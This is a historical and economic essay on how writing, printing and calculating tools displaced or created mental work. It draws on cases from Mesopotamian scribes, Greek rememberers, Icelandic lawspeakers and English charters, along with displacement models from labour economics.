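# Writing, printing and calculating machines: how earlier tools for mental work affected the people who did it

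## Tools that take over mental work, and how to tell whether they displace people

People have used tools to do mental work for about five thousand years. Writing let officials in Mesopotamia keep accounts without memorising them. Printing with movable type, which spread through Europe from the 1450s, made copies of a text without anyone writing each one out by hand. Calculating machines and later computers did arithmetic, and automatic exchanges connected telephone calls. People had done all this work before, often for pay, and historians and economists have tried to find out what happened to them. The question has drawn more interest lately because commentators compare artificial intelligence with writing and print.

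Cognitive labour means paid or assigned work that consists mainly of remembering, copying, calculating, classifying or deciding. Occupations such as clerk or bookkeeper each combine several tasks. A machine usually takes over particular tasks, and an occupation disappears only if little other work remains in it. A bookkeeper who no longer adds up columns still has to decide which column an expense belongs in, but someone whose only duty is adding up columns is much more likely to be displaced.

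### Storing, copying and transforming

To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, a person multiplies 47 by 6 and writes down 282, multiplies 47 by 30 and writes down 1,410, then adds the two to get 1,692. Writing provides storage, in this case by keeping the 282 while the person works out the 1,410, but the person still does all the multiplying.

A printed multiplication table helps in another way. Somebody worked out the products once, and printing copies them, mistakes included, as many times as the printer wants. A calculator instead transforms information by a rule. It takes in two numbers and the instruction to multiply, and puts out a number that was not among its inputs.

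Each kind of tool leaves different work for people. People must choose what goes into a written record, and later readers must be able to find and read it. Printing needs authors, and it needs correctors because an error in the type appears in every copy. A calculator's user must still know which numbers to enter, which operation to apply and how to work the machine, as Guest (2025) points out in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*. Many machines combine storing, copying and transforming information. Punched-card machines sort, count and add data stored as holes in cards, and a computer does all three. An automatic telephone exchange turns a dialled number into a connection by fixed rules, so it belongs with the transforming machines, though few people think of it as doing arithmetic.

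### Where the thinking happens

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that when a person works with pen and paper, the paper can be part of the thinking. They hold that a process outside the head is cognitive if it would plainly count as cognitive inside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits at all. Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, has the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Both walk to 53rd Street, and the stored address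 explains both walks in the same way, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked it up. The case is strong because Otto consults the notebook constantly, finds things in it easily, trusts what he finds, and consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time. They are less sure that the last condition is necessary.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, focuses on that condition of conscious acceptance. Without it, Otto would absurdly count as believing the telephone number of every listed person, since directory assistance is always available, easy to reach and trusted. But conscious acceptance happens inside the head, so restoring the condition gives the person a privileged role and makes it more natural to call the notebook a tool that Otto's mind uses. Rupert adds that outside records differ so much from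 biological memory that cognitive scientists should treat the two as distinct kinds. Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, drops the claim that the two are alike but keeps the rest. Sutton argues that notebook entries stay as written while memories blend and interfere with one another, and that the two work well together because they differ. Whatever its merits as metaphysics, Sutton's version is more helpful for the history of work because it directs attention to what the person still has to do.

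In his account of human evolution, *Précis of Origins of the modern mind*, the psychologist Merlin Donald lists three systems of memory that humans have and other primates lack: skilled imitation, language and external symbols. Only external symbols rely on a store outside the body. Donald calls these outside records "exograms", by analogy with "engrams", the traces that memory leaves in the brain. Exograms last longer than engrams, hold more, travel more easily and can be searched and rearranged in more ways. *The slow process* (Donald, 2007) describes modern societies as networks in which brains and other media share remembering and problem-solving, so that no individual has to hold all the necessary knowledge. People need training to join such a network. Reading becomes automatic only after years of practice, and a society that wants many readers has to pay for schooling. Donald concedes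 that brain imaging offers little direct evidence of how these habits shape the brain over a lifetime, but the need for training is much less doubtful. An external memory therefore creates work for scribes and teachers even as it relieves others of the need to remember.

Otto owns his notebook and benefits from it. In a workplace, though, an employer often buys the adding machine, and the clerk who used to do the adding may gain nothing from it. Whether the machine counts as part of anybody's mind does not affect whether that clerk keeps a job.

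### Four meanings of displacement

In the strict sense, displacement happens when a tool takes over a task and the people who did it lose work. But writers use the word for at least four things, and evidence for one can be useless as evidence for another.

When people say a tool has displaced workers, they most often mean that fewer people work in the occupation. This is the easiest change to measure, but the number of workers can fall by half without a single dismissal if employers stop replacing those who leave.

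Harm to incumbents, the people already in the occupation when the tool arrives, is harder to establish. Researchers have to follow the same people for years afterwards and compare them with similar people who were not exposed to the tool.

A third meaning of displacement is lower pay or lower skill. People may keep their jobs while the work gets worse, or they may lose an ability they once had. Plato's complaint that writing would erode memory, which Chang mentions in *Prosthetic Memories, Writing Machines*, concerns skill rather than jobs. Guest also uses "displacement" mainly for this kind of harm. An adult who can already add saves time with a calculator and loses no ability, but a child who hasn't yet learned may use it to avoid learning. Guest classifies the digital computer as having displaced human computers, people paid to calculate by fixed rules, because of the loss of skill.

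Finally, displacement can mean that demand for cognitive labour falls across society as a whole. Evidence from a single occupation cannot establish this, because the work may have moved to another occupation.

The case of American telephone operators shows that a tool can displace people in one of these meanings but not in another. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that after a city changed over, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. That is large-scale displacement in the first meaning. But the employment rate of young women who entered the labour market later did not fall, because women who might otherwise have become operators found other work, including secretarial and restaurant jobs. Women who were already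 operators when their city changed over were less likely than comparable women to be working ten years later, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. The finding about later entrants also leaves the fourth meaning open, because waiting at table is not cognitive labour in the sense used here, and employers could have bought less mental work from young women even if all of them had jobs.

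### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the standard framework economists use to explain changes in the totals. It treats production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task from people. It concerns how much labour employers want, whatever happens to particular workers. The productivity effect raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do, because automation makes production cheaper, which increases output and spending. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks at which people have an advantage over machines.

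The effects of displacement, reinstatement and productivity growth need not cancel out. In this framework, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but automation alone raises it only if the cost savings are large enough to make up for the lost tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

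The telephone case fits the scheme if a "new" task can be an old one that has spread to more employers. Mechanical switching had only modest effects on prices and service, so the productivity effect can hardly explain why later entrants found work. Feigenbaum and Gross credit reinstatement, but they note that typing and serving food were not new. Businesses found more uses for a kind of worker who had become easier to hire.

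### A worked example

The size of the productivity effect within a single trade depends mainly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. In a hypothetical trade, 100 clerks process 100,000 invoices a year, and a new machine halves the labour needed for each invoice. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and competition forces the price down in step with costs, the price also halves.

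Fifty clerks could now produce as many invoices as before, but the lower price brings in more business. Elasticity describes small changes, and halving the price is equivalent to many small cuts in a row, so the effect compounds. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2 to the power *e*. Each invoice now takes half the labour, so employment becomes 2 to the power (*e* − 1) times what it was.

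| Elasticity | Invoices per year | Clerks | Employment compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 141,000 | about 71 | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 200,000 | 100 | unchanged |
| 2 | 400,000 | 200 | 2 times |

The same machine can therefore eliminate 29 jobs in the trade, eliminate none, or add 100. This is a special case of the model in Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. In that model, the price equals the wage divided by output per worker, and employment equals the quantity demanded divided by output per worker. A one per cent rise in output per worker then changes employment by *e* − 1 per cent. Bessen built the model to explain factories. In American cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers.

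But the number of production workers making cotton and synthetic cloth in the United States fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of the loss, but Bessen's main explanation is that demand became less elastic. When cloth is expensive, many people go without, and each price cut brings in new buyers and new uses. Once most people have the clothes and curtains they want, further cuts increase sales only a little. There is no general reason to expect demand for calculations or copies to level off at the same point as demand for cloth, so the elasticity has to be estimated case by case.

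The assumptions are also open to doubt. If labour is only half the cost of an invoice and the other half stays fixed, halving the labour lowers the price by just a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 78 per cent and the number of clerks falls from 100 to about 89, whereas it doubled in the simple example. This matters for any product with a large material cost, such as a book, which needs paper however little the copying costs. Bessen also sets aside machines that replace the worker completely. Extra demand can't bring the old task back if each unit requires no labour.

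Employment totals also don't show whether the same clerks kept their jobs. A trade that grows from 100 people to 200 may have let most of the original 100 go and hired younger people who know the machine. Bessen (2019) makes a similar point in *Automation and Jobs*, that a whole economy may avoid mass unemployment and still force workers to make disruptive moves into new industries and learn new skills.

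### Four questions for each case

Four questions allow a comparison of cases as far apart as clay tablets and spreadsheets:

1. Which task moved to the tool, and which tasks stayed with people?
2. What happened to the people who had been doing it?
3. Did the total demand for mental work rise or fall?
4. Who set the tool's purpose?

Setting a tool's purpose means deciding what it is for and what counts as a good result, which is different from operating it. A clerk at an adding machine may press every key but have no say in which accounts to total or how many errors are tolerable. The economic models above leave out the question of who sets the purpose, because they take what people want produced as given. That question has to be answered separately from whether workers are displaced, since workers can keep their jobs but lose their say in the work, or lose the work to a machine while someone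 else still decides everything it is used for.

The evidence for the second and third questions is very uneven. Feigenbaum and Gross had complete American census records from 1910 to 1940, and they used family trees to trace women whose surnames had changed on marriage. Hardly anything of the kind exists from before about 1850. The United States census, for example, first recorded individuals' occupations in that year, and only for free males over fifteen. For earlier periods historians work from surviving books and tablets, contracts, guild rules and complaints. Surviving books give some idea of output, but estimating the number of copyists from it requires a guess at how much each one produced. Complaints show that some people felt threatened, but not how many lost their living. When historians find no record of unemployed scribes, the most likely reason is often that nobody recorded how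 many scribes there were.

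## Clay accounts and the first scribes in Mesopotamia

In the second half of the fourth millennium BCE, Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, grew into a city of about 200 hectares and perhaps 40,000 people. Its large institutions, which scholars conventionally connect with temples and palaces, controlled grain, animals and cloth and gave rations to their workers. Before anybody could write, officials there kept accounts with small pieces of clay. Archaeologists still argue about how much of writing came from those pieces.

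### From tokens to tablets

Excavators across the Near East have found thousands of small clay cones, spheres, discs and other shapes, the oldest from about 7500 BCE. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, who spent decades cataloguing them, calls them tokens. *Tokens and Writing* (Schmandt-Besserat, 2013) summarises her theory that people first counted by matching one token to each unit of goods, so three cones stood for three measures of grain. As cities grew, accountants added "complex" tokens, with incised lines or more elaborate shapes, for a wider range of goods.

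About 3300 BCE, accountants were also keeping sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls, called envelopes. A sealed envelope probably recorded a debt, according to *Tokens, Writing and (Ac)counting* (Wilding, Rowan and colleagues, 2017). Nobody could see the tokens without breaking the clay, so accountants pressed them into the outer surface as well. These impressions made the tokens inside unnecessary, and a solid tablet could replace the hollow ball. Schmandt-Besserat holds that the written signs for goods also began as pictures of tokens. Her best-known example is the sign for sheep, a crossed circle that resembles a clay disc with a cross cut into it.

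Zimansky (1993), reviewing the two volumes in which Schmandt-Besserat published her catalogue of tokens, entered the whole list into a database and counted each type. The roughly 7,400 tokens included 15 of the "sheep" type, one "cow" and 60 "nails". Later scribes recorded livestock very often, so a token for sheep should be among the most common. Of the 50 complex tokens that Schmandt-Besserat linked to written signs, 18 were known from a single example, and almost none of the complex forms had been found inside an envelope. Zimansky concluded that the figures came close to disproving the link between tokens and signs. He also doubted that a cone had meant the same thing everywhere for thousands of years, because people can make only a limited number of simple shapes in clay.

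The evidence linking plain tokens to writing is stronger. Englund, in *Accounting in proto-cuneiform*, also thinks Schmandt-Besserat over-interpreted her material, but he accepts that some of the simple shapes led to writing, for two reasons. People sealed these tokens in clay balls just before the first tablets appeared, and the marks the tokens left on some of the balls match the number signs on the tablets. If he is right, writing in Mesopotamia began with numbers, and the signs for goods came later from sources that remain unclear. The earliest tablets carry only numbers and seal impressions, so an official could read a quantity but often had to remember which goods it referred to. Slightly later tablets add one or two signs for a commodity, such as butter oil or textiles. Scribes at Uruk then developed the much fuller script that scholars call proto-cuneiform, in use from about 3200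 to 3000 BCE.

### A barley account

One proto-cuneiform tablet, probably from Uruk and now in the Schøyen Collection in Oslo, is small enough to lie in the palm of a hand. It has a single entry on the front and nothing on the back. *MSVO 3, 29 (P005340)*, in the Cuneiform Digital Library Initiative's online catalogue of such texts, gives a transcription and translation. The entry breaks down as follows.

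| Part of the entry | Reading | What an official no longer had to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of number sign | 3 × 1,800 + 180 + 6 × 6 + 1 + ⅕ = 5,617⅕ units, about 135,000 litres | How much |
| A time sign containing three circles and seven smaller marks | 37 months | Over what period |
| An ear of grain | Barley | Which commodity |
| Signs translated as "exchange" and "final account" | The type of record | Whether the account was still open |
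| Two signs read KU and ŠIM | Kushim | Who answered for it |

This was a lot to remember for three years. Englund (2024) notes in *Erlenmeyer archaic* that no other tablet of the period covers as many months. With the figure on clay, an institution did not have to rely on Kushim's memory or anyone else's.

To read the figure, a reader had to know things that were not written on the tablet. The small circle is worth six units in the amount of barley but ten in the number of months. On other tablets the same circle can mean ten pots of butter oil or a field of about six hectares. Modern scholars long assumed it was worth ten units in grain accounts too, and many of those accounts made sense only after the mathematician Jöran Friberg corrected the mistake in the late 1970s.

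The entry also has no word for delivering or receiving. Early accounts used few verbs and listed goods followed by a name or title, as Oracc's *Archaic Lexical Texts* explains. People at the time would have known from routine which way the barley went. CDLI's catalogue describes it as a delivery to Kushim for a temple brewery, but that is an interpretation. It isn't certain that Kushim was a person. Guinness World Records' *Sanga Kushim* calls Kushim the first person in recorded history, but Damerow (2012), in *Sumerian Beer*, notes that the ŠIM sign, probably a picture of a brewing vessel, occurs in the names or titles of both people and institutions.

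Scribes also had to work out the figures themselves. A school exercise from the same period lists batches of grain products with the barley each batch required. Sixty items at a fifth of a unit each needed 12 units of barley, and 6,000 items at a thirtieth of a unit each needed 200.

### Scribes and their schools

The exercise implies that some people were already learning accounting as a skill. In *The state of decipherment of proto-Elamite*, Englund counts more than 6,000 surviving proto-cuneiform tablets and fragments. About 85 per cent are administrative, and nearly all the rest are word lists arranged by subject, of the kind that pupils in later centuries copied to learn the signs. These lists make up less than 1 per cent of the tablets from the earlier of the two phases of proto-cuneiform, and almost 20 per cent of those from the later phase. The most natural explanation is that teaching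 had become a regular activity within the first few generations of writing, although a few lucky finds could also have shifted the percentages.

No one knows how many people did this work around 3000 BCE. The evidence is far richer for the Third Dynasty of Ur (Ur III), which ruled southern Mesopotamia from about 2100 to 2000 BCE, but it still doesn't give a total. Adams (2008), in *An Interdisciplinary Overview of a Mesopotamian City and its Hinterlands*, studied Umma, a province with some 27,500 known tablets from about 45 years, or roughly 600 surviving tablets per year. Adams describes the scribes as a small class but can't say how many officials it took to produce so many records. A staff list gives some idea of the proportion of scribes on farms. The farm personnel that the archaeologist Stephanie Rost considers include two scribes, ten inspectors of oxen and 54 cultivators, as well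 as ox drivers.

The occupation often ran in families. Widell (2022) reconstructs the inscription on one official's seal as "Ilum-asu, the scribe, the son of Bibi, the scribe". Gibson and Biggs (1991), in *The Organization of Power*, stress the role of "big families", which kept palace and temple offices through changes of government. Scribal skill carried prestige even among kings. In a hymn that Verderame (2023) quotes, the Ur III king Shulgi boasts that he has completely mastered subtraction, addition and accounts.

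The best evidence for how scribes were trained comes from the Old Babylonian period, about 2000 to 1595 BCE, especially from a building in Nippur that archaeologists call House F. Excavators found more than 1,400 tablets there in 1951–52, many of them reused as building material. Susanne Paulus, in *News & Notes* (2023), the magazine of Chicago's Institute for the Study of Ancient Cultures, describes an ordinary-sized house with room for only a handful of pupils. Their parents belonged to the local elite. Teachers taught in Sumerian, which nobody spoke at home any longer. They may also have flogged pupils for bad handwriting or for lapsing into Akkadian, their native language, as teachers do in the comic stories that the pupils copied. Scholars disagree about whether children started at five or six or at ten or eleven. The full course may have taken ten years.

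Much of that time was spent memorising. On one large tablet from House F, a pupil memorised multiples of 432 by repeatedly copying them out and rubbing them away. On the back, the same pupil wrote 126 titles and occupations from memory, a small part of lists that ran to thousands of entries. Writing spared officials from remembering particular amounts of barley, but, as Donald's point about training would suggest, it required a few children to spend years learning signs by heart.

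The school did not teach pupils everything they needed for a job. For instance, the curriculum at Nippur did not include balancing an account, which new scribes probably learned at work. Carter Rote, in another of the ISAC essays, writes that scribes could become administrators, jurists, teachers, military officials or priests, but warns that one school can't represent the whole region.

### Whether writing displaced anyone

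Writing clearly created the occupation of scribe. By the Old Babylonian period scribes had their own schools, a patron goddess and a range of posts, and none of this could have existed before there was a script to learn. Writing probably also increased the total amount of mental work, because people had to write, check and store the tablets and teach the next generation to do so. The growth in surviving records is weak evidence of this increase. Umma alone has left more than four times as many tablets as the whole proto-cuneiform period, but this is partly because looters happened to find the governor's archive.

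It is much harder to say what happened to the people who had kept the earlier records. Some may well have become the first scribes. The early tablets carry the same kinds of seals and numbers as the clay envelopes, which suggests that similar officials, perhaps the same ones, continued similar work in a new way.

People also kept working from memory long after writing began. Steinkeller (2004), in *The Function of Written Documentation in the Administrative Praxis of Early Babylonia*, argues that even under Ur III, a thousand years after Kushim, officials wrote most administrative documents after the events they recorded. He thinks people within each part of the system generally gathered, stored and consulted information without writing. If so, the tablets added to work done from memory and replaced only some of it.

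Almost all the evidence comes from the people who gained from writing. Someone who knew by heart what every household owed the temple would have left nothing for archaeologists to find, whether they kept their post or lost it. Historians can at least look for what became of such people in Greece, Iceland and England, where posts based on memory lasted into periods with fuller written records.

The scribes of Umma wrote a great deal but left out most of the province's shepherds. The province had about 25,000 sheep, which by Adams's estimate needed at least 500 full-time herdsmen. The records name 79 shepherd-supervisors over two generations and contain nothing about the people who helped them. Scribes who left out so many workers are unlikely to have recorded what happened to a few people who were no longer needed to remember accounts, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that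 no one was displaced. A gradual change, in which some officials learned to write and many others carried on as before, seems most likely, but no one can rule out that some people lost their positions.

### What the institutions counted

According to Damerow, seals, tokens and early writing originally served only to control an economy in which institutions collected goods and redistributed them. The institutions' administrators decided what to count and in what units, and one of the most important units was a worker's food ration. The sign for a daily ration is a picture of a clay bowl. Excavators have found great numbers of these bowls, which hold about 0.8 litres, a thirtieth of the barley unit on the Kushim tablet. Administrators also used an artificial year of twelve 30-day months. Englund infers that one barley unit was a labourer's ration for a month. At that rate, Kushim's barley would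 have fed about 150 labourers for the 37 months, though it was more likely meant for beer.

Scribes also counted labourers. About fifty early accounts list them, and one from Uruk divides eight people by sex, five females and three males, and then by age, down to infants. Scribes recorded herds of pigs and cattle in the same format and used the same number sign for young animals and children. The workers in some of these accounts were probably slaves captured in raids. Englund is unsure whether scribes used the same format because they ranked such people with livestock or just because it was a convenient way to draw up a list. In either case, an institution could use the lists to work out how many workers it had and how much food they would need.

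Ur III administrators accounted for labour in much more detail. One account in *Two Ur III Texts from Umma* lists work crews by foreman: 16 workers under Ur-gigir, 11 under Lugal-magure, and 17 under Lugal-mumag, plus another three in his crew who were sick. Workers with full standing in the community received two litres of barley a day during their months of service, while the lowest group of men got one litre. Most women in the mills and weaving shops also received about a litre, and scribes usually left out their names. Adams doubts that anybody could live on so little without help from relatives. Foremen whose crews missed their targets sometimes faced severe penalties, which could fall on their families after they died.

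Scribes had discretion within such a system, but they did not choose its aims. Shamash-hazir, a land registrar at Larsa, received letters from King Hammurabi telling him to grant land to particular people. The king specified the region and the size of the grant, and Shamash-hazir picked the plots. Hammurabi threatened him in writing after deciding that he had given rations to people who did not qualify. Old Babylonian scribes also wrote letters for people who couldn't write. Merchants at Umma may have kept their own accounts, but archaeologists have yet to excavate the houses where these would be.

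The control shown in the records could also differ a good deal from actual control in the fields. Adams argues that the Umma records were mainly used to hold a named person or office responsible, and that a neat and consistent account mattered more than an accurate one. Officials estimated barley harvests by eye before the crop came in, and he has found no sign that they later corrected the figures. In some livestock accounts, the ewes never die and bear only half the expected number of lambs. The two errors roughly cancelled out in a normal year, so a scribe could balance the books without counting the flock.

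## Official rememberers after writing in Greece, Iceland and England

Nothing survives about the Mesopotamians who kept accounts in their heads before the first scribes, but there is better evidence from Greece. Some Greek cities made remembering a public office and kept the office after they began carving laws on stone. These officials, called mnemones ("rememberers"), witnessed transactions such as land sales and testified in court if a dispute arose later.

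Historians disagree about the exact duties of the mnemones, or "rememberers", but their word could be legally binding. A mid-fifth-century BCE law from Halicarnassus, on the coast of what is now Turkey, made whatever the mnemones knew binding when people tried to reclaim land and houses. The citizens had this law carved on stone, using writing to protect the authority of memory. About a century later, Aristotle's *Politics* lists "mnemones" as one of several titles for officials who kept written registers of contracts and court judgments. Those cities had kept the old title for different work. Nobody knows whether the older rememberers learned to keep registers or were replaced by people who already could.

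### Spensithios, hired to write and remember

In about 500 BCE, a Cretan community called the Dataleis hired a man named Spensithios to write down and remember the city's public business, both sacred and secular. His contract is on a piece of bronze armour. Tribulato (2017), in *Decisione della polis per lo scriba Spensithios*, calls the contract the first intact document to record the creation of a "technical" public post. The Dataleis promised Spensithios and his descendants their keep and freedom from all taxes. His yearly pay included fifty jugs of new wine, from whichever plot of land he chose.

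He also ranked high. He could attend and take part wherever the kosmos, the chief magistrate, was present, and he performed the public sacrifices that had no priest of their own. He owed a contribution of meat to the men's dining hall, which Tribulato reads as a sign that he was one of the leading citizens. Unlike the kosmos, he apparently had no power to seize goods from people who broke the rules.

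Scholars agree fairly well on the verb for his writing, which probably comes from "Phoenician letters", an early Greek name for the alphabet. The verb for his remembering is harder to interpret. It may mean that he memorised the city's business before or instead of writing it down. In Crete it may also mean that he looked after the written documents and quoted from them when asked. If so, "remembering" already meant managing an archive.

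The Dataleis barred everyone else from either task unless Spensithios or most of his adult descendants requested it. Any earlier rememberers would have lost their position through this clause, but the contract mentions none. Tribulato suggests that magistrates such as the kosmos may previously have done the remembering among their other duties. In that case, they would have lost a duty but kept their living. The contract also gave one family control of the public record for as long as the arrangement lasted.

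### The Icelandic lawspeaker

Iceland had no king of its own. Its chieftains met every summer at a general assembly, the Althing. The country's only secular official was the lawspeaker, who served renewable three-year terms. *From Lawspeaker to Lawbook* (Gísli Sigurðsson, 2004) traces the holders of the office from the tenth century until the office ended.

Iceland's lawspeaker recited the whole law over three summers. Under the rules translated in Canadian Mysteries' *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás*, any new law became void if the lawspeaker left it out of the recital. A lawspeaker who was unsure of a section had to consult at least five other legal experts the day before, and anyone who intruded on their discussion without permission was fined three marks of silver. A small group could therefore settle in private what the law was. The job also required a strong voice. Grímr Svertingsson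 gave it up in 1003, after two summers, because he had gone hoarse, and his sister's son took over.

Grágás, the collection that preserves these rules, survives only in manuscripts from the thirteenth century and later. Helgi Skúli Kjartansson has argued that the duty to recite became part of the law only in the twelfth century. Sigurðsson accepts that the manuscripts can't prove an earlier date, but he thinks lawspeakers must have pronounced on the law in some form before then, since people without books had no other way to confirm or teach it.

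In the summer of 1117 the Althing decided to have the laws written in a book. Foote (2002), in *1117 in Iceland and England*, quotes the account of Ari Þorgilsson, a priest who wrote within about ten years of the event. Over the winter the lawspeaker, Bergþórr Hrafnsson, worked on the text with other experts at the farm of the chieftain Hafliði Másson. They could also propose changes to laws they thought outdated or unclear, and new laws where none existed (Pedersen, 1999). The next summer clerics read the text aloud to the Law Council, the legislative body of the Althing. According to Ari, everyone was content and nobody objected.

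Bergþórr, whose job was to recite the law, seems to have stood and listened. Sigurðsson wonders whether he realised that any young priest could now read out what he had spent his youth learning. No source records what he thought. He stayed in office until 1122, and the post continued for another century and a half.

| Years in office | Lawspeaker | Evidence that he could read |
|---|---|---|
| 1123–34 | Guðmundr Þorgeirsson | None |
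| 1135–38 | Hrafn Úlfheðinsson | None |
| 1139–45 | Finnr Hallsson | On a list of priests from 1143 |
| 1146–55 | Gunnarr Úlfheðinsson | None |
| 1156–70 | Snorri Húnbogason | Called a priest in one set of annals |
| 1171–80 | Styrkárr Oddason | None |

Men with no known book learning thus held the office for 36 of the 58 years after Bergþórr. Little is known about any of them, so some may have been able to read, but the chieftains did not insist on a priest. Lawspeakers also continued to decide points of law. Grágás includes two of Guðmundr's rulings, on poor relief and on summoning jurors in homicide cases, as additions to the existing written law.

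The lawspeakers' authority did shrink in one respect. They and their chosen experts had once had the final say on the wording of the law, but under another rule in Grágás, when two lawbooks disagreed, the bishop's copy at Skálholt prevailed. Many earlier historians assumed that lawspeakers were glad to be spared the effort of memory, but Sigurðsson sees the writing of the laws as a first step by allies of the Church in encroaching on the lawspeakers' role. Hafliði's marriage into the family of the first bishop of Skálholt is consistent with this view. However, the rule about Skálholt may be later than 1118, and Bergþórr, himself a lawspeaker, helped to write down the laws.

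Sigurðsson's other evidence is the decline of one family. Gunnarr the Wise, his son and probably two of his grandsons were all lawspeakers between 1063 and 1155, and no source connects any of them with book learning. After 1155 the family lost the office for a century, regaining it only through a priest who had married into a more powerful clan. Sigurðsson suggests that the family had been reluctant to take up writing. That is a reasonable guess, but one family is a small sample, and this one was also on the losing side of a feud in the 1180s and 1190s. If writing did harm the family, it harmed the descendants who might have expected the post, since no lawspeaker is known to have lost office because of it.

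From 1181 the office of lawspeaker was held by the Haukdœlir, a powerful clan close to the bishops, and it later passed back and forth between them and another powerful clan, the Sturlungar. Since the clans competed for the office, it probably still carried real influence. Its most famous holder, Snorri Sturluson, grew up in a centre of learning and wrote down a great deal of traditional poetry and myth, so he benefited from both book learning and oral tradition.

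The lawspeakership ended because Iceland changed rulers. The Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway in the early 1260s, and in 1271 a royal lawbook began to replace the old laws. Writing made it easier for a distant king to impose a code, but the elected office of lawspeaker disappeared because the king replaced it with a lawman he appointed. Even so, Sturla Þórðarson, who held the new post from 1272 to 1276, had been lawspeaker in 1251.

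### Charters and elders in England

In England, remembering was seldom a formal office. In the eleventh century, people outside the royal court and the great monasteries asked the elders of their community about property or custom. Michael Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* (first published in 1979) describes how documents took over much of this role between the Norman Conquest in 1066 and the death of Edward I in 1307.

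About 2,000 charters and writs survive from the whole Anglo-Saxon period, compared with tens of thousands from the thirteenth century. People may simply have taken better care of later documents, so Clanchy instead measured the growth in documents by the sealing wax used in the chancery, the office that wrote the king's letters. *The English Royal Chancery in the Thirteenth Century* (2023) gives his figures as a little over 3 pounds of wax a week in the late 1220s and more than 30 in the late 1260s, which means that consumption doubled about every twelve years.

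The University of Oregon's *The Emergence of "Extensive" Rule in England* points out that every royal letter carried a seal, and that a royal official recorded the wax used at the time. The wax records also cover the routine writs that began lawsuits, which clerks never copied onto the chancery's rolls. If seals became larger or clerks more wasteful, the records would exaggerate the growth in royal letters, though hardly by enough to explain a tenfold increase. They also leave out all documents produced by anyone other than the king.

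People were much slower to trust documents than to produce them. In 1102, during a quarrel between King Henry I and Archbishop Anselm over the appointment of bishops, three bishops reported what the pope had told them in person, but Anselm's side had a papal letter that contradicted them. Anselm's companion Eadmer records that the king's supporters preferred the bishops' word to sheepskins blackened with ink. They had some reason to be wary, since forgery was common and many writers had not yet learned to date their letters. Even people who owned charters rarely consulted them at first.

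By the end of the thirteenth century the king's lawyers had reversed the preference. In the *quo warranto* ("by what warrant") cases, Edward I's attorneys challenged great landowners to prove their right to privileges such as holding a court. The attorneys often argued that only a specific statement in a charter counted as proof. Few charters were that exact, so nearly all the great landowners risked losing their privileges. In the 1290s the government suspended the cases and conceded that a privilege held "from time out of mind" was legitimate. Powerful families could thus rely on memory when their documents were inadequate, but Clanchy thinks the principle that property depended on writing was by then permanently established.

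The elders had no salaries to lose, but they lost standing. Their memories were as good as before, but courts gave them less weight. None of the usual meanings of displacement covers this loss. The vocabulary of remembering outlasted the elders' authority, and the Exchequer, which managed the king's revenue, gave the title of remembrancer to officials who kept written memoranda.

### The demand for clerks

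Clanchy estimates that people may have written eight million charters in the thirteenth century for smallholders and serfs alone, or about 80,000 a year. If a clerk could write four short charters a day on 250 days a year, only 80 full-time clerks would have been needed. The work must have been spread across the country, and many of those who did it probably made most of their living in other ways.

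Charters were only part of the new work. By Edward I's reign, writs from the king or from lords reached every village, and somebody had to read them and reply. Landowners and towns kept their own records, partly to defend themselves against the king's records. The town of Wallingford listed its glovers, butchers and other tradesmen, with the sum each owed for the right to trade.

England may not have had enough clerks for the survey that Edward I ordered in 1279. Commissioners in every county were to list all villages and holdings, and some named every serf. Original returns survive from only a handful of counties, in an area between Oxford and Cambridge. Clanchy suggests that the commissioners could perhaps find enough clerks only there, since students who took notes at lectures could also do the king's writing. The other returns may have been lost, so this is only a clue to a shortage.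 Still, all the signs are that written government needed far more literate labour than the older system had.

The clerks had little say in what they wrote. Wild notes in *Images and Indexing* that the main government departments used set templates and one style of heavily abbreviated Latin script. The rolls also contain cartoons, and Wild asks how far these were the clerks' own idea. The king decided what the chancery was for, and reformers who wanted to restrain him in 1258 made control of it one of their main aims. But no single person controlled the whole written record, because abbeys, lords and even serfs held their own charters and could use them against one another.

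### Plato's warning

Plato wrote the *Phaedrus* in about 370 BCE, when Greeks had been using an alphabet for some four centuries. In it Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus several inventions, including writing. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that an inventor is a poor judge of how an invention will affect its users. He predicts that learners who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories, so writing will remind them of things without helping them remember on their own. He also says that they will read widely without a teacher and seem wise while knowing very little.

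Socrates also objects that a reader who asks a question of a text only gets the same words again. He adds that the text reaches people who cannot understand it, and that its author isn't there to explain or defend it. Socrates prefers conversation, in which a teacher can adapt to the learner, though he allows that a wise person may write down reminders for old age.

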